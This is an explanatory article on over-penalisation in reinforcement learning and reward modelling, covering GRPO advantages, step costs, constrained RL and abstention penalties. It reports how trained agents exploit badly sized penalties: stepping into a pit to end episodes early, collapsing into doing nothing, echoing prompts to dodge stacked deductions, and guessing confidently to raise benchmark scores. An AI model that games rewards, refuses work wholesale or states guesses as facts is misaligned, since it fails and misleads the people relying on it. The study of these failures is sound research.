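# Over-penalisation and miscalibrated negative feedback in reinforcement learning and reward modelling

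## What a negative reward does to a learning system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use this method to train robot arms, game players and large language models. A penalty is a negative reward or a deduction from a positive one. Designers penalise wrong answers, broken formatting, robot crashes and wasted time. One good reason to use penalties is that mistakes are often easier to detect than good performance. Li and Shi (2026) make this point in *RLVP* about agents that place phone calls or handle support tickets, where a simple rule can catch a call made outside business hours but no simple rule can confirm that a negotiation is going well.

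Penalties can also teach a system to fail quickly, to attempt nothing, or to avoid behaviour that had no part in the failure. Over-penalisation is negative feedback that makes a system worse at its goal than a smaller penalty, a better targeted one, or none at all would. The harm comes mostly from the arithmetic of learning, starting with how a score becomes a change in behaviour.

### From score to update

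A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its actions or words. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, such as a robot's walk across a room or a language model's full answer to a question. When the result can be checked, the rollout is scored by a verifier, a program or model that marks an output right or wrong, such as a test suite for code. For qualities like helpfulness and tone, which a test suite can't check, trainers use a reward model, which has learned to score outputs in place of a human judge.

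The update itself fits on one line. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the common shape of all policy-gradient methods as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely. Ψ is a number that measures how well things went. The parameters move in that direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the larger its magnitude, the further they move.

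The crudest choice for Ψ is the raw reward. This works, but noisily, so most methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy ordinarily scores in that situation. The remainder is the advantage: how much better or worse the rollout scored than the baseline. The subtraction leaves the average update alone, for a simple reason. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so no update can raise them all together, and a bonus that goes to every action equally has nothing to push on:

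$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This holds for any baseline b that does not depend on the action.

An action that is always penalised can still become more common during training. Suppose a policy picks A or B with equal probability, where A always earns −1 and B always earns −3, and one parameter raises A's probability as it increases. With raw rewards and a step size of 1, a rollout of A lowers the parameter by 0.5 and a rollout of B raises it by 1.5, for an average rise of 0.5. Subtracting the baseline of −2 gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, so either rollout raises the parameter by exactly 0.5. The average update is the same, but it no longer varies between rollouts. In the same way, a reward of +1 discourages an action wherever the policy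 usually gets +3. The sign of the advantage determines whether training encourages a behaviour, so a designer can learn little from the signs of the rewards alone.

Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced for mathematical reasoning and used again in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), dispenses with that network. It collects several rollouts on the same prompt and compares them with one another:

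$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Group normalisation, used in GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a problem all fail, three with a reward of −1 and one, a near miss, with −0.2. The mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the three have an advantage of −0.58 and the near miss has +1.73. Training therefore makes the near miss more likely, even though it failed. If all four had earned −1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, however large the shared penalty. This is common in practice. On a multi-stage file-handling task, Li and Shi found that 65% of training iterations under a success-only reward produced no learning signal for this reason. In its usual form, GRPO also gives every word of a rollout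 the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one, and dividing by the standard deviation changes a penalty's effective size.

Many set-ups include a KL anchor, a training term that penalises the policy for drifting from its starting model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is the average, over the policy's current outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. If the starting model gave one answer 20% and the other 80%, and training has swapped those figures, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼, or about 0.83. With a coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.083. The anchor should soften the effect of an oversized negative reward, because the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts further. But designers should check that the anchor is present. Lambert reports that KL terms have become less common as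 the field has moved to verifiable rewards, and that many adaptations for reasoning models switch them off.

### When a constant changes the best policy

Adding the same constant k to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies if every episode lasts T steps, because every total rises by kT. The same is true for a language model that gets one reward per answer, because the baseline also rises by k and subtracting it removes the constant. But if the agent can affect when the episode ends, the constant adds k times the number of steps, so a negative k penalises long episodes and a positive k rewards them, whatever happens in them.

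An agent is 15 steps from a goal with a reward of +5 and one step from a pit with a reward of −6. Reaching either one ends the episode. Each step adds a reward of −c, and future rewards are not discounted. The return is therefore 5 − 15c for walking to the goal and −6 − c for stepping into the pit.

| Cost per step, c | Walk to the goal | Step into the pit | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −7 | pit |
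| 0.79 (exactly 11/14) | −6.79 | −6.79 | tie |
| 0.4 | −1 | −6.4 | goal |
| 0.2 | +2 | −6.2 | goal |

The two options break even when 5 − 15c = −6 − c, which gives a step cost of c = 11/14. Above that, heading straight for the pit is the best policy for the reward the designer wrote, so an agent that does it is not malfunctioning. The designer presumably meant the step cost to make the agent hurry, and it does, but the quickest way to finish is to enter the pit.

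Suppose the step penalty c continues until step 15 even after the agent has fallen into the pit. The pit then returns −6 − 15c and the goal still returns 5 − 15c. The goal's return is higher by 11 for any c, so with the length fixed, the constant no longer affects which outcome is better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests that poor results in tasks of varying length may partly explain why researchers so often force every task to the same length.

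*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives thresholds for the textbook version of the example. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns, with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1, and each move has a one-in-five chance of going astray. At a step reward of −0.04, the best policy is to take the long way round to avoid the −1 exit. Below −1.6284, it is generally to make for the nearest exit, even if that is the −1, and above zero it is never to leave.

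In a real training run, the sign of the reward alone can strongly affect what an agent learns. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied imitation learning, where a discriminator network rewards an agent for resembling an expert. In one experiment, the discriminator was untrained and frozen so that it output 0.5 for everything, which gave the agent the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward encourages survival and survival is most of the task. Another popular form of the reward tends to be negative early in training, and agents trained with it commonly learn to end the episode sooner instead of imitating the expert. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this bias with two copies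 of a three-state world, one with a reward of +1 at every step and the other with −1. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well on one and badly on the other.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy was to learn a reward for the state after the ending instead of leaving it at zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can still hinder learning when an episode has several possible endings and only some of them are the goal, as with the pit. A cruder fix is to add a penalty for ending badly or a bonus for each step survived. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends either, and says that earlier work had not stressed the danger enough. At c = 1, the penalty for the pit would have to exceed 9 before the walk became worthwhile.

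Step costs are still useful when every way an episode can end is good. For a landing task, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) deliberately kept every reward at or below zero, because the end of an episode generally meant success and delay was the behaviour to discourage.

### Four faults

A penalty can go wrong in four ways, and they need different repairs.

A negative reward can be too large. In the pit example, the agent goes into the pit when c = 1, but it goes to the goal when the penalty for the same behaviour is 0.4.

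A negative reward can penalise actions that did not cause the failure. Suppose a booking agent gets nineteen steps right and then the airline's server crashes. If every step in the rollout gets the same negative advantage, training makes the nineteen good steps less likely along with the twentieth.

A negative reward can be disproportionate to the harm it penalises. Suppose a late reply and the deletion of a customer's records each carry a penalty of 1. An agent that can avoid two late replies by deleting the records gets a higher total reward by deleting them.

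A penalty can also be unrelated to the aim of training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a mathematics problem that deducts 0.5 if the response does not end with its answer in a box, and that cannot fall below zero. A derivation whose steps earned 0.5 therefore scores zero if it lacks the box, the same as a page of nonsense. The deduction is useful in that set-up because a program reads the final answer from the box, but it would serve no purpose if copied into a system where a person reads the answer.

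One penalty can have several of these faults at once, but the distinction between them matters. If a penalty is misplaced, shrinking it only makes the system learn the wrong lesson more slowly, and a correctly placed penalty can still do severe damage if it is ten times too large.

### Strict is not the same as excessive

A harsh penalty is over-penalisation only if the policy would achieve its aim better with a smaller penalty, a better targeted one, or none at all. Otherwise, the penalty is merely strict. Telling the two apart requires a second training run with the penalty changed, because the difference isn't visible in the reward function.

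Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. Their agents do household chores in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated house, and tend to get stuck repeating actions such as opening the same fridge. The researchers trained two agents with identical settings, except that one lost a fortieth of the success reward whenever an observation repeated an earlier one in the episode. Forty repeats therefore cancel a whole success, and an episode can run to fifty steps. After 100 training steps, in scenes new to both agents, 61.8% of the unpenalised agent's steps repeated an old observation, against 36.6% for the penalised one. The penalised agent found the object it was looking for in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for the unpenalised agent, and completed more tasks. The exact figures deserve some caution because they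 come from a small model and one pair of runs, but the penalty clearly helped. The agent also couldn't easily avoid the penalty through useless actions, because an action that achieves nothing tends to bring back a familiar observation and so is penalised more than trying something new.

Penalties can also enforce rules that a success reward does not measure. Li and Shi penalised an agent for destructive commands on a benchmark of real command-line tasks. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A loss of competence could hardly have shown up at such low success rates, but on their simpler test tasks, success stayed high with the penalty. The penalty therefore seems strict but not excessive. In *The Surprising Effectiveness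 of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) even improved models by training them only with penalties for wrong answers.

### Collapse into inaction

A policy can also learn to avoid penalties by doing little or nothing, which is called collapse into inaction.

If the agent by the pit can also stop at once for a total of 0, stopping is its best option at c = 0.4, where walking to the goal totals −1 and the pit totals −6.4. Walking is better than stopping only if c is below 1/3, and that assumes the agent always reaches the goal. A beginner that reaches it on one walk in ten, and otherwise takes fifteen steps without reaching it, averages 0.5 − 15c, so stopping is better at any c above about 0.033. A per-step penalty that leaves a competent policy with a clearly positive total may therefore teach an agent to stop at once before it has become competent.

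Without the +5, no policy can do better than zero, which the agent can get by stopping. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero on every run. They regard the collapse as a mistake in how the rewards were set up, not a fault of penalties themselves, and recommend keeping a success reward dominant. A success reward is necessary but not always enough, since the walk at c = 0.4 has one and still scores worse than stopping. Penalties also need care because, by Li and Shi's own analysis, the success reward is the same for all rollouts while every one fails, and the penalty is often the only signal changing the policy.

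*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) trains a policy to decide when to call a resource-intensive simulator, with a reward of −1 per call. Under that reward alone, the policy could have scored zero, the maximum, by never calling the simulator and never finishing the task. The paper therefore adds a penalty to any episode that ends without reaching its target, sized so that every failure totals one less than the worst possible success. With a budget of ten calls, the worst success scores −10. An agent that makes three calls and runs out of time has −3 and receives a further −8, for a total of −11.

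A collapsed policy is hard to revive. If all the rollouts in a group stop at once, they all score zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy has no successes to learn from. The KL anchor does not reliably pull the policy back either. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses language models that lose reward for wrong answers and none for declining. It finds that the policy can drift towards answering nothing despite the anchor, and that escape is possible but comes extremely late. Meanwhile, errors keep falling, so anyone who tracks only errors will see steady improvement. The damage is visible in coverage, the share of questions or tasks that the system attempts.

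## Setting the size of a penalty

When an agent can act or hold back, the sizes of its rewards determine how sure of success it has to be before acting pays. Suppose success earns g, failure costs λ and doing nothing earns 0. An agent that succeeds with probability p averages pg − (1 − p)λ per attempt, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + g}$$

The table applies this with g = 1. Its last column gives the average reward per attempt for an agent that succeeds 85% of the time.

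| Penalty λ | Break-even success chance | Average reward at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | +0.175 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.50 |

Doubling the penalty from 4.5 to 9 raises the break-even point by only eight percentage points, but that is enough to switch this agent from always acting to never acting. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of λ to g, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it.

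It is safer to choose the threshold first and derive the penalty from it. For a threshold t, the penalty is λ = gt/(1 − t). With g = 1, this gives 3 for a threshold of 75%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. If doing nothing has a value b, the threshold becomes (λ + b)/(λ + g). A penalty of 1 for doing nothing (b = −1) therefore lowers the threshold at λ = 9 from 90% to 80%. The same calculation applies when trainers want a language model to abstain from questions it would get wrong.

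The code editor Cursor applies this reasoning in its Tab model, which either suggests a programmer's next edit or shows nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) illustrates the model's training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. With these values, a suggestion has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code, so the product's threshold may differ.

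The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer unwanted ones. A well-sized penalty should have this effect, but the figures are the company's own, and its post gives no results for other penalty sizes. A designer could also leave the model alone and filter its output. Jackson and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, was found in 2022 to use a small separate model that suppressed suggestions scoring below 15%. An advantage of a filter is that its threshold can be changed without retraining the model.

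### Several penalties at once

Penalties that look modest individually can add up to more than the reward. Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe such a case in *RLNVR*, where they trained a very small language model to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. The reward, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, measured how closely a post resembled earlier posts that had drawn a strong response.

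In the first run, the posts were varied for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight attempts in each batch were the same headline followed by the same link, so they earned identical rewards and the model had nothing to learn from. Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for attempts that resembled one another. The model then began repeating phrases within a single post, so they penalised repetition too. After they added further deductions for echoing the prompt, for suspicious patterns and for empty replies, the model fell back on echoing first its prompts, then its standing instructions, then anything familiar. According to Krishnan and Evans, any original post risked several deductions at once, and echoing was the safest choice left.

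The paper's figures are inconsistent. The listed penalties add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, and the paper gives 0.85 as the harmful total, but it then says that the repair cut the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. That is a 70% cut, in line with the 60–75% reduction the paper reports, so the list may describe the repaired penalties. The paper also proposes a "golden rule" that stacked penalties should not exceed 50% of typical positive rewards. Even for a reward of 0.8, the rule would allow only 0.4 in penalties, less than half the repaired total. No experiment in the paper tests the rule, so it is best treated as a heuristic.

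Penalties that are tolerable alone can together make training favour a worse reply. In a simple example, a good reply is worth 0.5, and three automatic checks each deduct 0.3 when triggered. Each check misfires on 20% of good replies, so the expected deduction is 3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the good reply nets 0.32 on average. Training will therefore favour a bland reply worth 0.35 that never triggers a check. With only one check active, the good reply would net 0.44 on average and still beat the bland one.

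The good reply wins again if each deduction is below 0.25, or if the misfire rate falls below one in six. Another fix is to apply only one deduction, however many checks fire. If the misfires are independent, at least one occurs on 48.8% of good replies, and the net value becomes 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.488, or about 0.354, which is just enough for the good reply to win.

The 50% rule would limit the three deductions to 0.25 in total, or about 0.083 each. The good reply would then net 0.45, well above 0.35 but below a bland reply worth 0.48. The expected deduction needs to be smaller than the lead that good work has over the safest alternative. A designer can estimate both by running the checks on work already known to be good.

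### Letting a cost limit set the penalty

Designers often know how many violations they can tolerate but not which penalty would hold the policy to that number. Constrained reinforcement learning lets training find it. The policy maximises its expected reward J_R while its expected cost J_C, such as the number of collisions per episode, stays at or below a limit d. The usual method attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ to the constraint:

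$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big)$$

The multiplier acts as a penalty per unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a learned price of violating the constraint. *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, gives the update, here with η for the step size:

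$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

This rule tends to overshoot. Suppose a policy starts with 10 violations per episode, the limit is 2 and η is 0.1. Let the optimal violation rate for a multiplier λ be 10 − 8λ, or zero if that is negative, so a multiplier of 1 would just meet the limit. Learning takes time, so the policy closes only half the gap to that rate each round. The second and third columns of the table follow the usual rule.

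| Round | λ, usual rule | Violations | λ, with proportional term | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 6.80 | 1.60 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.40 | 1.40 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 1.01 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 2.31 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps growing until violations fall below the limit. By round 3 it is 1.42, well above the 1 that would be enough. Violations drop to 0.43, which is far more cautious than the designer asked for and presumably lowers the reward. The multiplier then falls below 1, and violations rise above the limit again.

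Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the problem to control theory, where an engineer would call the usual update pure integral control. They added the two other terms of a standard PID controller. With e for the current excess J_C − d, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\, e + K_I \sum e + K_D\, \Delta e\Big)$$

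The proportional term, K_P e, shrinks as soon as the excess shrinks. The derivative term, K_D Δe, depends on how fast the excess is changing, so it can lower the multiplier while the cost is still falling towards the limit. The last two columns of the table show the effect of adding only a proportional term, with K_P = 0.1. The penalty starts higher but begins falling immediately, and violations never drop below 1.45 or rise back above the limit.

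Stooke and colleagues reported the best results up to that time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. That record no longer stands, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still warns that this kind of training can oscillate, and it points to newer controllers from 2026.

A PID controller can itself build up too much penalty. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running total of the excess grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average. If the excess stays at 8 for ten rounds, a plain total reaches 80, while an average that moves a tenth of the way each round reaches about 5.2 and can never pass 8. The drawback is that the penalty fades to zero once the excess has been zero for a while, so a policy that needs a lasting penalty to stay within the limit will settle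 somewhat above it.

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) trained agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Because the model may be wrong, the researchers added a penalty to its predicted costs wherever it was uncertain. A penalty large enough to guarantee safety in theory can leave no policy that stays within the cost limit. They therefore scaled the penalty down and adjusted the scale after each episode based on the gap between the measured cost and the limit. They argue that a fixed scale would be too weak at some stages of training and strong enough to discourage exploration at others.

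*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a cruder rule. It starts with a chosen penalty and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within the limit, until the penalty reaches a fixed minimum. Fourteen cuts roughly halve it. This removes excess caution, but the rule never raises the penalty, so it can't correct a starting value that was too low.

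### The smallest penalty that is still safe

When a violation ends the episode, a designer can sometimes calculate the penalty in advance. It has to exceed the penalties the agent could avoid by failing. In the pit example, where each step carried a penalty of 1, the penalty for the pit had to exceed 9 because falling in spared the agent a long walk.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this into a formula. They call the result the Minmax penalty:

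$$\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}} = \min\Big\{R_{\text{MIN}},\ (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to reach an ending from any starting point, under any policy that eventually reaches one. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions always work as intended and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. Penalties therefore need to be larger when tasks are long or actions are unreliable.

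The paper's simplest example is a chain of four states. The agent can step straight into an unsafe state, which ends the episode, or take two steps to the goal, and each step has a reward of −1. With reliable actions, D is 2 and C is 1, which gives a penalty of −2. This penalty is right because the safe route has a total reward of −2, so with any lighter penalty the agent would get more reward by failing.

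When actions are unreliable, the formula can give a much larger penalty than the task needs. Suppose the first step goes to the wrong state 40% of the time, and the second leaves the agent where it is 40% of the time. D is still 2, but C falls to 0.2, so the formula gives −10. Comparing the two policies directly shows that any penalty below about −2.7 makes the safe choice better. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present the Minmax penalty as an exact limit, but in their own tests on the chain, a smaller penalty calculated without the diameter also produced safe policies when the outcome was close to random. The formula is therefore better read as giving a sufficient penalty, which may not be the smallest one that works.

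Calculating D and C exactly requires knowledge of every policy, which nobody has for a realistic task. The paper's practical method instead sets the penalty to the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far for any situation. In simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym, agents trained this way learned to reach their goals while avoiding hazards, whereas earlier methods often violated the constraint. In another experiment, on a small grid with a lava square, large penalties lengthened training, so a penalty can delay finding the best policy even when it leaves that policy unchanged.

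Delay matters too when the agent discounts future rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as permanent, with a reward of −C at every step from then on (C here is a cost, not controllability). Suppose a mistake leads to that state within H steps. In the worst case the agent collects the highest reward r_max until then, while the safe alternative earns only the lowest reward r_min for ever. With a discount factor of γ per step, safety is better when

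$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a mistake whose consequence arrives within 10 steps needs a penalty of about 0.11 per step. The penalty rises to about 1.7 per step if the consequence can take 100 steps, and to about 151 if it can take 500. If an agent ignores a distant danger, the designer may therefore need a very large penalty, or an earlier warning signal, which needs only a small penalty.

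When some violations are tolerable, Jiang and colleagues give a bound for that case. They subtract λ times an episode's total cost if that total exceeds a limit c_max. To keep the chance of exceeding it at or below α, it is enough that

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}}{\alpha\, c_{\max}}$$

Here Ψ* is the best return when the agent ignores the limit, and Ψ̄ is the best return when it never exceeds it. If these are 100 and 80, the limit is 10 and the tolerated chance is 5%, a λ of 40 is enough. Each violating episode then loses at least 400, and 5% of 400 is 20, which is what the agent could gain by ignoring the limit. At a tolerance of 1%, a λ of 200 is enough. A much smaller λ may work, because the bound assumes that every violation gains as much return as possible.

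### Sweeps of penalty size

Designers often skip these calculations and instead train the same agent at many penalty sizes. Most published sweeps are older and use small agents, but they show several ways a search for the right size can fail.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated report, covers SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles containing fragile patterns of living cells. Agents had to finish a task without disturbing unrelated patterns, and a coefficient λ set the penalty for disturbance. When the task was to remove patterns, no value of λ gave a good compromise between performance and safety. Small values made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance dropped sharply, but the agent was no safer until λ rose further and the damage fell to near zero.

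On a harder task, creating new patterns, every agent in the sweep scored below one that did nothing. On a navigation task, no penalty taught the agents to avoid fragile patterns and walk through robust ones instead. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it stayed substantial. The agents presumably never learned to tell the two kinds of pattern apart, which increasing the penalty can't teach them to do.

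A penalty multiplier that works in one implementation may be useless in another. ICLR Blogposts describes an attempt to reproduce earlier work that penalised the force applied by the motors of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. At fixed multipliers of 10 and 100, the robot applied no force and stood still. At 0 and 0.00001, it moved fast and kept tumbling, while a multiplier learned during training produced a steady walk within the force limit. In the original study, a multiplier of 0.1 reduced the reward to −0.4. In the reproduction, which used PPO, the robot still earned about 1,500 even with a multiplier of 1.0. The article suggests that PPO's limit on the size of each policy update may have weakened the penalty's effect.

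Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, varied the penalties for an agent that defends a simulated company network. The original penalties were 0.1, 1 and 10, depending on what the attacker had achieved. They divided all three by ten, multiplied all three by ten, or multiplied only the two larger ones by ten. They trained 15 agents on each version against each of two scripted attackers, one that knew the network's layout and one that had to explore it. The table gives average scores over 100 steps, always measured with the original penalties, so scores closer to zero are better.

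| Penalties used in training | Informed attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the larger two multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

None of the changes made a significant difference to the final score against the informed attacker, but two of them severely harmed performance against the exploring one. Multiplying only the larger penalties changes which policies are best, so some effect was to be expected. Dividing everything by ten doesn't change which policy is best, yet the agents ended up far worse. Bates and colleagues suggest that small, rare penalties gave too weak a signal. Another possible contributor is the bonus that their version of PPO gives for trying varied actions. The bonus stayed the same size, so it counted for ten times as much relative to the penalties.

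### What the learner receives

In training with group normalisation, common for language models, dividing every reward by ten would have had no effect on the advantages at all. Suppose four attempts at a prompt earn 0, 0, 0 and −λ. The mean is −λ/4 and the standard deviation is √3λ/4, so the penalised attempt has an advantage of

$$A = \frac{-\lambda + \lambda/4}{\sqrt{3}\,\lambda/4} = -\sqrt{3} \approx -1.73$$

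λ cancels out, so the penalised attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 100. The same happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. If k of G attempts incur the penalty, each of those has an advantage of −√((G − k)/k), so the size of the update depends on how rare the fault is in the group. One penalised attempt among 16 gets −3.87, more than twice the −1.73 for one among four.

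Normalising rewards within each group can undo the break-even calculation. For example, if success earns 1, failure −9 and not acting 0, the designer wants the model to act only when its chance of success is above 90%. In a group of two attempts where one acts and the other does not, normalisation gives acting an advantage of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. If both act or neither does, the two advantages sum to zero and put no net pressure on the choice. On average, training therefore encourages acting whenever the chance of success is above 50%, whatever the size of the penalty. Larger groups that mix successes, failures and inaction restore some of the penalty's influence. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores all of it in this example, because a failure then counts nine times as much as a success.

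A large penalty can also shrink the differences between the other attempts in the group. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −λ, for one success, two attempts that did nothing and one failure. At λ = 1, the success has an advantage of 1.41 and the inactive attempts have 0. At λ = 9, the success has 0.74 and the inactive attempts have 0.49. Training still favours success over doing nothing, but the margin falls from 1.41 to about 0.25. The failure's advantage only drops from −1.41 to −1.72, so the larger penalty mostly weakens the preference for success over doing nothing.

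Subtracting the mean reward can turn a penalty into a positive advantage. *CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded correct mathematics answers with the model's confidence and wrong ones with minus its confidence, so that confident errors would be penalised most. Suppose a model makes seven attempts, with three confident errors at −0.9, three hesitant errors at −0.1 and one hesitant correct answer at 0.3. The mean is about −0.39. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation gives each hesitant error an advantage of 0.62 and the correct answer 1.48. The three hesitant errors together have 1.85, so training pushes harder towards hesitant errors than towards the correct answer.

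In one of Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the model produced only wrong answers after a few steps, with confidence several orders of magnitude below normal. Their remedy keeps rewards for correct answers between 0.8 and 1 and penalties between −1 and −0.8. In the example, the hesitant errors move to −0.8 and the correct answer to 0.8, which gives every error a negative advantage. On a standard mathematics test, the smaller of two models scored slightly higher with the remedy than with ordinary GRPO, at 64.3% against 63.1%. The collapse without the remedy is strong evidence that the reversal can damage training.

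Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, measured how often failures receive a positive advantage. They trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1 and 0.5 for right judgements and −1 and −2 for wrong ones. In one early batch, 18% of rollouts were failures with a positive advantage. In one of their examples, a wrong judgement earned −1 in a group with a mean reward of −1.125, so its advantage before any division was +0.125.

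CoRPO keeps the baseline at or above the lowest reward that counts as correct, which was 0 in this task, so the wrong judgement's advantage becomes −1. Before normalisation, penalty size also matters again in groups where every response fails. Four rewards of −1 give four advantages of −1, and four rewards of −2 give four advantages of −2, whereas subtracting the group mean would have reduced both sets to zero.

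The measured benefits are mixed. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per problem, both on the kind of task used in training and on the other kind.

| Trained on | Test | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Garg and colleagues stress that CoRPO transfers better to new kinds of task, but one of the two gains is only 0.2 points, and CoRPO does worse on the kind of task it was trained on. A positive advantage for a failure is also not always a mistake, because a near miss, like the one in the earlier group of four failures, may contain most of a correct solution, and reinforcing it can help a weak policy start improving. Garg and colleagues limit their rule to tasks where correctness is objective but the scores are poorly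 calibrated, so that a slightly better score among failures is weak evidence of progress.

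## Letting a model abstain without teaching it to refuse everything

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models encourages it. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

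Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. Developers who train for high scores will encourage guessing.

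Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty. In the simplest version of their proposal, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. At λ = 1, the birthday guess scores about −0.99 on average, so abstaining is better. Answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). A model that knows its chances and maximises its expected score will answer exactly the questions above that threshold, so its expected accuracy on them will be at least that high. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also suggests partial credit for expressing uncertainty, which would raise the threshold further.

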